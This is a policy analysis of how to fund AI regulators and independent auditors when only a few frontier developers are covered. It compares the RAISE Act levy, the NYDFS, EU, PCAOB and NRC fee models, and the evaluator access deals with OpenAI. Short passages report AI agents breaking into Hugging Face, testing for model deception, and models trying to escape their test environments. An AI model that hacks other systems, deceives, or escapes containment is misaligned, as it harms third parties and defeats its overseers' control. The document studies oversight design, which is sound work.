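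Equal shares are the hardest to manipulate, since a developer can avoid paying only by staying outside the law's scope. However, two covered companies that merge would pay one share instead of two.

Revenue is easy to verify but may have little to do with AI. If a retailer with $300 billion in sales and a small AI laboratory joined the original three developers, it would pay $10.1 million of the $12 million, even if the office spent little time on it. Counting only AI revenue would solve this problem, but a company that sells AI as part of an office software package would then have to decide how much of the price was for AI, and would have a reason to choose a low figure.

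Training compute is closer to the activity that legislators want to regulate, but harder to verify. Under the Shapley rule, developers would argue about how much capacity each of them needs. If the middle developer convinced the office that it needed only $4 million of capacity instead of $6 million, its share would fall from $2.5 million to $1.5 million and the largest developer would pay the extra $1 million.

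### New York's levy

New York has adopted a levy but has not yet settled how to divide it among developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies the levy to large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, administers the law.

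The department must assess these developers "in pro rata shares" for its operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. Pro rata means in proportion, but the Act does not specify whether the shares should be based on revenue, compute, workload or simply the number of developers. In the example, the smallest developer's bill could therefore range from about $108,000 to $4 million, depending on how the department interprets "pro rata".

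DIGIT can decide by regulation how to divide the costs, but the state does not appear to have proposed a formula. A guide to the law published by National Law Review in late November 2026 advises developers to put assessments on their filing calendars but gives no amount or method. DIGIT had opened registration by then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The deadline to register is January 1, 2027, so some developers may register before they know what they will owe.

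The total levy is also uncertain. The New York radio station WRFA reported in September that DIGIT had made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, and that more staff would follow. Until then the department had relied on existing employees with experience in technology, cybersecurity and AI. Part of those employees' pay could count as an indirect cost, so the levy may exceed the new office's budget.

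The levy has no cap, and the office can add to its own workload. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the office may require additional reports, including information after a critical safety incident. Developers would pay for any staff the office hired to read them.

Large developers will also pay for some work that others cause. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents, and the office must review those reports. Members of the public may submit reports too. Only large frontier developers pay the assessment, which spares small companies entirely but weakens the link between who causes the work and who pays for it.

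It is less clear who will pay for enforcement. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, but her office is separate from the department that collects the levy. The Act mentions only the expenses of administering its obligations, and a developer could argue that these do not include the cost of suing developers.

A large developer that doesn't pay its assessment on time may, after notice and a hearing, have to pay a civil penalty equal to the amount it owes. If the penalty is added to the original debt, the developer pays double. If it only recovers the debt, paying late costs little beyond the hearing, though the ban on operating without paying the required share is a much stronger deterrent.

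### The formula for virtual-currency firms

The same department already uses a detailed formula to charge virtual-currency businesses. It began licensing these firms in 2015 but at first had no power to charge them for their supervision. Cabral, Weed and Castañeda (2023), in *NYDFS' Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity*, explain that applicants paid a $5,000 fee, while the law charged the department's costs to companies regulated under the banking and insurance laws. Banks and insurers presumably covered whatever supervision costs the fee did not. The legislature changed the law in 2022, and the department adopted the formula in April 2023.

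The formula has two main parts. The supervisory component pays for monitoring firms, processing changes to their licences and answering their questions, and the department divides this cost according to each firm's size. The regulatory component is the remaining cost, which the department splits equally among all firms. Mondaq describes the first as the variable cost of regulating larger, more complex firms and the second as the baseline cost of examining everyone.

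*Section 102.2* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations uses two measures of firm size. The department divides half of the supervisory hours according to the value of the virtual currency each firm holds for customers, averaged over four quarters, and the other half according to each firm's number of transactions in New York in the previous year. It classes each firm as small, medium or large on each measure. On each measure, the three classes account for 5, 15 and 30 percent of the total hours, and the firms within a class split its hours equally. A firm that stores a lot of currency but rarely trades may be large on the first measure and small on the second.

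The definitions apply the percentages inconsistently. Two paragraphs apply them to half of the supervisory hours, while the paragraphs that calculate a firm's hours apply them to the total. Since 5, 15 and 30 add up to 50, applying them to the total for each of the two measures distributes all of the hours. Applying them to half distributes only half of the hours, and the cost of the rest is added to the equal share.

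The table applies both readings to the $12 million office, assuming that supervision accounts for $6 million of the cost and that each of the three developers is in a different size class on both measures.

| Reading of the percentages | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages of all supervisory hours | $5.6 million | $3.8 million | $2.6 million |
| Percentages of half the supervisory hours | $4.8 million | $3.9 million | $3.3 million |

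Cabral and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of total hours, as does Mondaq. This is also the more natural way to cover the whole cost. Even on that reading, the smallest developer would pay 0.52 percent of its revenue, compared with 0.01 percent for the largest. Most of the smallest developer's payment comes from the part of the bill that is split equally.

The size classes could produce odd results if New York used them for AI developers. The formula works as expected when there are many small firms and a few large ones, because the many small firms split a small share of the bill. Frontier AI may have the opposite pattern. With seven large developers, one medium and one small, each large developer would pay about $0.5 million of the $6 million for supervision. The small developer would pay $0.6 million and the medium one $1.8 million, more than three times as much as each large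 developer. The medium class pays more per company than the large class whenever it has less than half as many members.

The department could prevent this by redrawing the classes, which, according to Mondaq, it reviews every year. A simpler solution would be to give each developer a weight, such as 1 for small, 3 for medium and 6 for large, and split the supervision bill in proportion to weight. With those weights, a large developer would pay six times as much as a small one, however many of each there were.

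The department can charge a company directly for work on that company alone. It multiplies each person's hours by the average cost of staff at that grade and adds the cost of travel outside New York. If it hires a contractor, it can pass on the contract price and some administrative expenses. The company has 30 days to pay. These special assessments would suit AI audits or incident investigations, which can vary greatly in cost. The cost of answering routine questions stays in the common pool, so companies aren't billed separately for asking them.

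Cabral and colleagues have two main criticisms of the formula. It uses size as a proxy for complexity, although a large firm with one simple service may need less supervision than a small firm with several risky ones. It also gives the superintendent, who heads the department, so much discretion that companies cannot easily predict their bills. The superintendent decides how much overhead to add to the hourly rate, how much of the department's general expenses to include and when to charge a firm separately. Cabral and colleagues think this uncertainty is a particular problem for new entrants, who have no earlier bills to guide them.

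Perkins Coie's *NYDFS Implements Virtual Currency Assessments Rule* (2023) reports that the department declined to create a process for appealing assessments, though a firm can discuss its bill with officials or challenge it in court. The department sends four estimated quarterly bills and adjusts the total at the end of the year. This helps a firm's cash flow but does not help a company considering New York predict what its first year will cost.

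### The EU's fee for large online platforms

The EU charges large online platforms and search engines for their supervision, and caps each provider's fee according to its profits. Under the 2022 Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 43 requires the Commission to charge their providers for the estimated cost of this work. Fees are proportional to each service's average number of monthly users in the EU, but no provider pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year. If the cap reduces one provider's fee, other providers make up the difference.

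The cap keeps the fee affordable for companies that make little money, but it also means that a provider with hundreds of millions of users pays nothing if it makes a loss. When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, challenged its fee of about €11 million in 2024, it argued that profitable companies were paying for loss-making ones that might be just as much work to supervise. Meta's net income was $23.2 billion in 2022, so its cap was $11.6 million, or about €11 million. The cap therefore probably determined Meta's fee, and without it Meta might have paid more.

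TikTok also went to court, disputing how the Commission had estimated user numbers. On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the two companies' fees for 2023. The court ruled that the method for counting users was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act rather than in decisions on individual companies. A delegated act is a general regulation that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

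The court left the effects of the decisions in place while the Commission corrected the fault, for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so the companies did not get an immediate refund. The Commission said the court had found no error in the principle of the fee or in the amounts. It said it would adopt the method in a delegated act and then issue new decisions.

New York could face a similar dispute under its own law if the department billed developers using a formula it had never adopted as a regulation. The RAISE Act describes the division of costs only as "pro rata shares", so the department would decide nearly everything that determines a developer's bill. Publishing a proposed rule first would take longer but would let developers object to the method before they had to pay.

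Capping each fee at a share of profit would work poorly for a small group of AI developers, some of which may lose money. Suppose the largest of the three developers earns a profit of $10 billion, the middle one earns $400 million and the smallest makes a loss. If fees were capped at 0.05 percent of profit, the three would pay at most $5 million, $200,000 and nothing, respectively. The $12 million office could collect at most $5.2 million, and there would be no other companies to cover the rest. The developers would need combined profits of at least $24 billion to fund the whole office under this cap. The EU can use such a cap because several of the platforms it supervises belong to some of the most profitable companies in the world.

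### The fee that funds the US audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Most of its money comes from those companies, while the auditors pay smaller fees for registration and annual reports. Section 109 of the Act divides the main fee among public companies in proportion to their market value, averaged over the previous year to limit the effect of brief changes in share price. Brokers and dealers pay a separate portion.

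Companies with an average market value of $75 million or less pay nothing. Above that threshold, the fee is proportional to value, so a company just over it owes very little. To illustrate with round figures, if companies worth a combined $60 trillion had to pay $350 million in total, a company worth $76 million would owe about $440 and one worth $1 trillion would owe about $5.8 million. If the total were instead split equally among 5,000 companies, each would owe $70,000.

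The board's rules make some allowance for complexity. Investment companies, such as mutual funds, pay one-tenth of the ordinary rate and owe nothing unless they are worth more than $500 million. A fund can hold billions of dollars in assets and still have fairly simple accounts. An AI regulator could likewise charge a lower rate to a class of developers that needed less supervision, which would partly answer Cabral and colleagues' objection to basing charges on size alone.

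The board also has an inexpensive way to make companies pay. An auditor may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts until it has checked that the company has no overdue fee, and a public company can hardly do without that opinion. A state that required AI audits could likewise have the auditor confirm that the developer has paid the levy before issuing its report.

Market value would be harder to use for AI developers. A private company has no daily share price, so a regulator would have to rely on its latest funding round, which may be a year old or include special terms that inflate the figure. The market value of a company like the hypothetical retailer would also include a lot of business unrelated to AI. But a fee based on market value would reach some developers that other measures miss. A laboratory worth $20 billion with no sales would owe nothing if costs were divided by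 revenue or if the EU's profit cap applied, although it might need as much oversight as a company with a popular product. Under a market value fee, the laboratory would contribute while its investors still had money to spend, unless the law's coverage threshold excluded it for having no revenue.

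## What changes when only a few very large developers are covered

If five companies split the cost of an office that needs $20 million a year, each pays $4 million, ten times what each would pay if there were fifty. But a law that covers only five AI developers probably covers very large ones, which can easily pay that much. The size of each share then matters less than whether the office can keep its income when a company leaves, and whether the people who check a developer can displease it without losing income they need.

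### When one payer leaves

If n developers split a fixed bill equally and one of them leaves, each remaining share rises by 1/(n − 1) of its previous size. The table applies this to the office's costs of $20 million, an invented figure, assuming they stay the same.

| Payers at the start | Share of each | Share after one leaves | Share after two leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4 million | $5 million (+25%) | about $6.7 million (+67%) |
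| 10 | $2 million | about $2.2 million (+11%) | $2.5 million (+25%) |
| 50 | $400,000 | about $408,000 (+2%) | about $417,000 (+4%) |

A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford another $1 million, but the office is more vulnerable when only a few developers fund it. If one of five developers disputes its bill and withholds $4 million during a court case, the office loses a fifth of its budget, enough to employ 16 specialists at $250,000 each. The loss would be only 2 percent if fifty developers shared the cost and one withheld its payment.

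Charging developers in proportion to revenue protects small developers but makes the office depend more on its largest payer. Suppose the largest of the five has 40 percent of the group's revenue and so pays $8 million. If it leaves, every other developer's bill rises by two-thirds. In general, when a developer that pays a fraction s of the total leaves, the other bills rise by s/(1 − s).

A developer could leave the covered group by merging with another covered company, giving up frontier work or falling below the coverage threshold. Several could leave together if investors lost interest in AI, because they all sell similar products and many depend on the same kind of funding. Congress could also end a state office's levy by passing a law that overrides the state's.

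The office could protect itself by building a reserve. If each of the five developers paid an extra $200,000 a year, the reserve would reach $4 million after four years, enough to replace one developer's share for a year. Legislators could also charge a departing developer for one more year, or commit public money to cover a shortfall.

### Nuclear reactors and housing finance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has relied on fees from a shrinking industry. Federal law requires it to recover about 100 percent of its budget, excluding some activities, from applicants and licence holders, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) estimates the fees at $819.7 million, with just over $152 million excluded. Licence holders would pay $630.3 million of this in annual fees, and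 the other $189.4 million would come from charges for specific services, such as reviewing an application. The annual fee for each operating power reactor was $5,319,000 in fiscal 2025, according to Syfert's *10 C.F.R. § 171.15*, a copy of the regulation.

The number of operating reactors fell from 104 in 2012 to 92 in 2022, before two new units in Georgia brought it back to 94. If the reactors had split a constant $500 million a year in fees equally, each would have paid $4.8 million in 2012 and $5.4 million in 2022, an increase of 13 percent. If five AI developers split a constant total the same way and one left, the fees of the other four would immediately rise by 25 percent. The closure of one reactor out of 94 adds about 1 percent to the others' fees, or $57,000 at the 2025 rate.

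Congress responded to the reactor owners' complaints about rising fees by capping the fees. Under the text in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), the annual charge for an operating reactor must, "to the maximum extent practicable", stay at or below its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. The commission can waive the cap for one year if it submits its reasons to congressional committees.

A limit on fees can conflict with a duty to recover nearly the whole budget. If Congress capped fees for the AI office at $4.5 million per developer, five developers could cover its $20 million budget at $4 million each. Four could pay at most $18 million, leaving the office $2 million short, and three could pay at most $13.5 million, leaving it $6.5 million short. The cap protects the remaining companies from higher fees, but it shifts the risk of a shortfall to the regulator unless the law provides another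 source of money.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, identified this gap in a March 2026 proposal to cap the commission's service fees. The Alliance proposed that neither applicants nor other licence holders pay the costs above the cap, but did not say who would.

So far the commission has also been able to spend less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2015* (2015) lists a budget of $1,015.3 million, while the 2026 estimates imply about $970 million, despite more than a decade of inflation. Annual fees nevertheless make up a larger share of the industry's payments, about 77 percent under the 2026 proposal compared with the 64 percent the commission announced in 2015. The increase may partly reflect a stricter recovery rule, since in 2015 the commission had to recover only about 90 percent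 of its budget. An office covering five AI developers would have less room to cut if one left, because it would need much the same rules and tests for the remaining four.

Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, the licence holder for a closed reactor still owes an annual fee, at a much lower rate, as long as spent fuel remains on the site. An AI law could similarly charge a reduced levy to a company that has stopped training frontier models but still stores their weights or sells access to them.

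The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects fees for about a hundred reactors, while the Federal Housing Finance Agency has only 13 payers. The agency supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the 11 Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other banks. It collects assessments from all of them without a yearly vote in Congress, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac pay most of the total.

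The agency's history suggests that a handful of companies can reliably fund a regulator if the payments are compulsory and the companies cannot easily leave. Both mortgage companies kept paying their assessments after the agency took control of them in September 2008, during the financial crisis, but the government had rescued them. A failing AI laboratory might not be rescued, and its customers could move to a rival within weeks.

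The previous regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a weaker funding arrangement. The two companies paid for the regulator, but Congress had to approve its budget every year, and critics said the companies used their influence in Congress to keep it weak. The present agency doesn't need Congress to approve its budget, but it is still subject to political control. In 2025 its director, Bill Pulte, made himself chairman of both companies, which are the two largest contributors to the agency's budget.

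### How much income one client may provide

A private auditor has a harder problem than a regulator, because its clients can usually hire another auditor. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a financial auditor that receives more than 15 percent of its fees from one listed company for two years in a row must tell the people who oversee that company's management. It must also consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's opinion. After five years above 15 percent, it must normally give up the client.

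EU law uses the same percentage but a different timetable. If a listed company provides more than 15 percent of an audit firm's fees in each of three consecutive years, the firm must discuss the threat to its independence with the company's audit committee, which considers whether another auditor should review the work. If the fees stay above 15 percent, the committee can let the firm continue for at most two more years.

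These rules don't apply to AI evaluators, but they provide a useful test. Suppose a specialist auditor has no other income and charges every client the same fee. With six clients, each accounts for 16.7 percent of its income, and with seven, each accounts for 14.3 percent, so the auditor needs at least seven clients to stay below the warning level.

A specialist auditor needs at least seven covered developers as clients to pass the test, so none can pass if only five or six developers are covered. Two auditors can both pass only if at least fourteen are covered. An estimated five to ten American companies build frontier systems, and at the lower end of that range even an auditor with a monopoly would fail.

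An auditor needs even more clients if fees are unequal. If one developer pays $4 million because it has more models to review and the others pay $2 million each, the auditor needs 13 clients. Its revenue must be at least about $26.7 million to keep the largest fee within 15 percent of the total.

Auditors could share clients. If two auditors each did half of the work at all ten developers, each would receive 10 percent of its income from each developer. This doesn't help when there are only five developers, because each developer would still provide 20 percent of each auditor's income. Both auditors would also have to learn every developer's systems.

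Earning income from other work is a more promising way for an auditor to keep each client at or below 15 percent of its total income. An auditor that charges $2 million per client would need a total income of at least $13.3 million. With four clients, it would have to earn $5.3 million of that elsewhere, and with two, $9.3 million. A large accounting firm could easily meet the limit, but a small laboratory that only tests frontier models could not.

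The percentage also measures only money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the question is also whether an auditor will lose business if it publishes an unfavourable report. An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose the access to models that it needs.

### Bargaining over access

The balance of power between a developer and an auditor depends mostly on what happens if they fail to agree. When audits are voluntary, a developer can refuse terms it dislikes and carry on, but the auditor loses access to advanced systems that nobody else can provide. If only five companies have such systems, one refusal leaves the auditor unable to examine a fifth of those companies.

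A compulsory audit before release can reverse this position. Suppose only one auditor is qualified, an audit costs it $1 million, and each month of delay costs the developer $10 million in profit. The developer would rather pay an extra $9 million than wait a month, so the auditor can charge far more than its costs. It could also insist on wider access or a harsher report. A second qualified auditor with available staff would remove most of this advantage, unless it already worked for the developer's closest rival.

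Evaluators already feel pressure to stay on good terms with developers. Brundage and colleagues add that the two sides usually negotiate in private, so outsiders seldom see what they agree to. Auditors in other fields face similar pressures, but mandatory audits, standard terms and regulators partly offset them.

There are several documented examples from 2026, most of them at OpenAI. In June, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. METR attributed the requirement to the sensitive information it had received. Readers can't check whether OpenAI changed a conclusion, though the requirement alone doesn't show that it did.

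After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR staff and another researcher examine its records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

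The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes a disagreement within OpenAI about that inquiry. OpenAI said its vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI assigned to work with METR, said he had worried that METR would get too little access.

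OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. It is unclear from public evidence who is right, but Korbak said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties. Auditors depend on such conversations to learn what documents leave out.

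The most detailed terms come from the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that.

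Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They will take no payment, though OpenAI will provide computing and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It may also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

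Apollo has more time, with a team of six at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). However, it may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. It can publish what it learns in those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

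Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the narrow scope and pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company has offered more than outside testers usually get, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

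*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. Such delays are common in computer security, where early publication could help attackers. But the delay gives the developer some control over when customers and regulators learn of a problem.

A large developer could buy its assessor. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The main audience for Goodfire's assessment is OpenAI's own researchers, so it may resemble contract work more than an audit.

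Anthropic's agreement with METR is wider. It includes office space, hardware and internal tools, and employees should share information with METR except in categories such as the designs of the company's models. According to The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic said those designs had a high risk of leaking. The concern is reasonable among direct competitors, because an evaluator that works at both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same year could accidentally reveal one company's methods to the other.

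All these arrangements are voluntary, so they show how much leverage a developer has when it can refuse, but they provide little evidence about compulsory audits.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a common fund so that developers do not choose their assessors or pay them directly. Leading developers would each contribute, for example, 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company by Koivula and Tlaie's estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set qualifications for assessors, choose them and pay them. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

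If five developers each contributed $10 million to a shared fund, it could pay for 25 audits at $2 million each. An auditor could then criticise a developer without losing that developer's fee. But the auditor would depend on the fund for most of its income, so the fund's managers would also need to be independent of the developers. If contributions were voluntary, one developer could still cut the fund by a fifth by leaving. Basing contributions on capital spending would also be awkward, because a laboratory that rents its computers may have little capital spending. The cloud company that owns the computers records the purchase.

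When auditors are paid from a pool, a regulator can also assign them to companies. The best evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the plants, paid them a fixed rate from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

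The experiment changed several things at once, so its results cannot isolate the effect of assigning auditors. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. A regulator with five AI developers and two qualified auditors has few ways to assign them, and if one auditor has a conflict of interest with a developer, only the other can audit that developer. The repeated measurements may be easier to copy, because a second team could repeat a tenth of an auditor's tests at each developer without being qualified to do the whole audit.

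Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period. Suppose a new auditor must first spend $1 million learning a developer's systems. Changing auditors every two years would then cost $500,000 a year, while changing every ten years would cost $100,000 a year. Ten years is the basic limit for listed companies in EU law, but it is a long time in this industry, since Anthropic was founded only in 2021. If only two auditors were available, a developer would return to its original auditor at the second change, and if there were only one, rotation would be impossible. Rotating staff within a firm avoids this problem but doesn't change the firm's financial interest.

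Brundage and colleagues list other sources of payment, including insurers and businesses that use AI in high-risk fields. They recommend more research rather than any one payment model, because there is little evidence about the alternatives.

| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main difficulty with about five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | All contributing developers | One departure removes a large part of the money |
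| Assignment | A regulator | The developer or a levy | Few qualified auditors to choose from |
| Rotation | The developer, within limits | The developer | Auditors run out, and each new one has to learn the company |
| Payment by insurers | The insurer | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | Few past claims on which to base a price |
| Payment by business users | A body that represents them | The users | Each user gains if others pay |

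Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate audits, because they pay when a dangerous system causes harm. This incentive works for common accidents with limited damage. But a catastrophe at one of five developers could exceed what any insurer can pay, and Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be too widespread for ordinary insurance. If insurers exclude such harms from their policies, they have no reason to fund audits of those risks.

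None of these payment methods gives an auditor access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, yet OpenAI decides what Transluce can see. Legislators would need to add a right to inspect records, interview staff and publish conclusions, with a quick way to settle disputes about trade secrets. The November agreements already include a simpler step. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its findings. Readers can then judge how much to rely on a report, though they still won't know what the missing evidence contained.

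### Resident staff, capture and missing comparisons

A regulator that supervises five companies can know each of them well. Placing four resident specialists at each developer, at $350,000 a year per specialist, would cost $7 million a year. The same arrangement for 200 developers would cost $280 million. Residents learn which records matter and which employees understand a system, and they can notice a change in practice months before a yearly audit would reveal it. In the six-day inquiry at OpenAI, by contrast, outsiders had to make sense of a large, unfamiliar set of records quickly.

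The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. It has generally limited them to seven years at one site, because people who work beside a company's employees for long enough may come to share their assumptions, a form of capture that can happen without a bribe or job offer.

Financial supervisors have had the same trouble. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of the world's largest financial companies, with a dedicated team for each. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed its staff about why they had failed to prevent the banking crisis. He found a culture too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks. Moving resident inspectors between developers would help, but it would also increase the risk that they carry secrets from one competitor to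 another.

A small group also gives a regulator few cases to compare. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that each developer has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident each year, and that good auditing would cut this to 5 percent. With five developers over three years, the chance of no incident is about 21 percent without good auditing and 46 percent with it, so a clean record is weak evidence that the audits work. With 50 developers over the same period, the regulator could expect 15 incidents without good auditing and seven or eight with it, a difference large enough to notice.

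A regulator could learn more by counting near misses, such as blocked attempts by a model to escape its test environment, because near misses happen more often than disasters. Developers would have to define and report near misses in the same way. The regulator could also compare results with those of foreign evaluators, since there may be ten or fifteen such companies worldwide even if one country has only five.

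### Will developers remain few?

Some legal scholars, including Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, expect AI to become a natural monopoly. A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to use, so a company with many customers can spread the training cost across them. Those customers also supply data that improve the next model. If this is right, the number of covered developers may fall, and the fee base would become even less stable.

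Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree. They accept that only about three companies are at the frontier, but note that others roughly match the best models of six months earlier at a fraction of the cost. They expect this to continue, partly because better algorithms keep making a given level of capability cheaper. They also argue that user data matter less now that developers improve models mainly through reinforcement learning on tasks with answers a computer can check. A newcomer needs engineers who can build good training tasks, and a large customer base doesn't provide them.

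The main example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which followed OpenAI's GPT-4o. The argument depends on followers being able to keep up, which may be harder if the leaders keep their best models for internal use or use AI to speed up their own research. The argument is still a good reason not to assume that one company will end up with the whole market.

More competition may not increase the number of companies that pay for oversight. A follower that spends a fraction of what the leaders spend may stay below a threshold based on AI spending, and an American levy may not apply to DeepSeek and several other followers, which are Chinese. The AI market could therefore have dozens of suppliers while only the five to ten American companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted in 2025 pay for oversight. Revenue thresholds are more likely to bring in new payers, because they stay at $500 million while AI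 sales grow.

Competition could also change how much the covered developers can afford to pay. Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which AI companies have huge revenues but very thin profit margins. A levy based on revenue would still raise enough to fund a regulator, but one capped at a share of profit might not.

If growth brought the number of covered developers to 15, the loss of one would raise the others' equal shares by 7 percent instead of 25. Two specialist auditors, one with seven clients and the other with eight, could then each get less than 15 percent of their fees from any one client. If two developers merged and another stopped frontier work, only 13 would remain, and one of the auditors would again get more than 15 percent of its fees from a single client.
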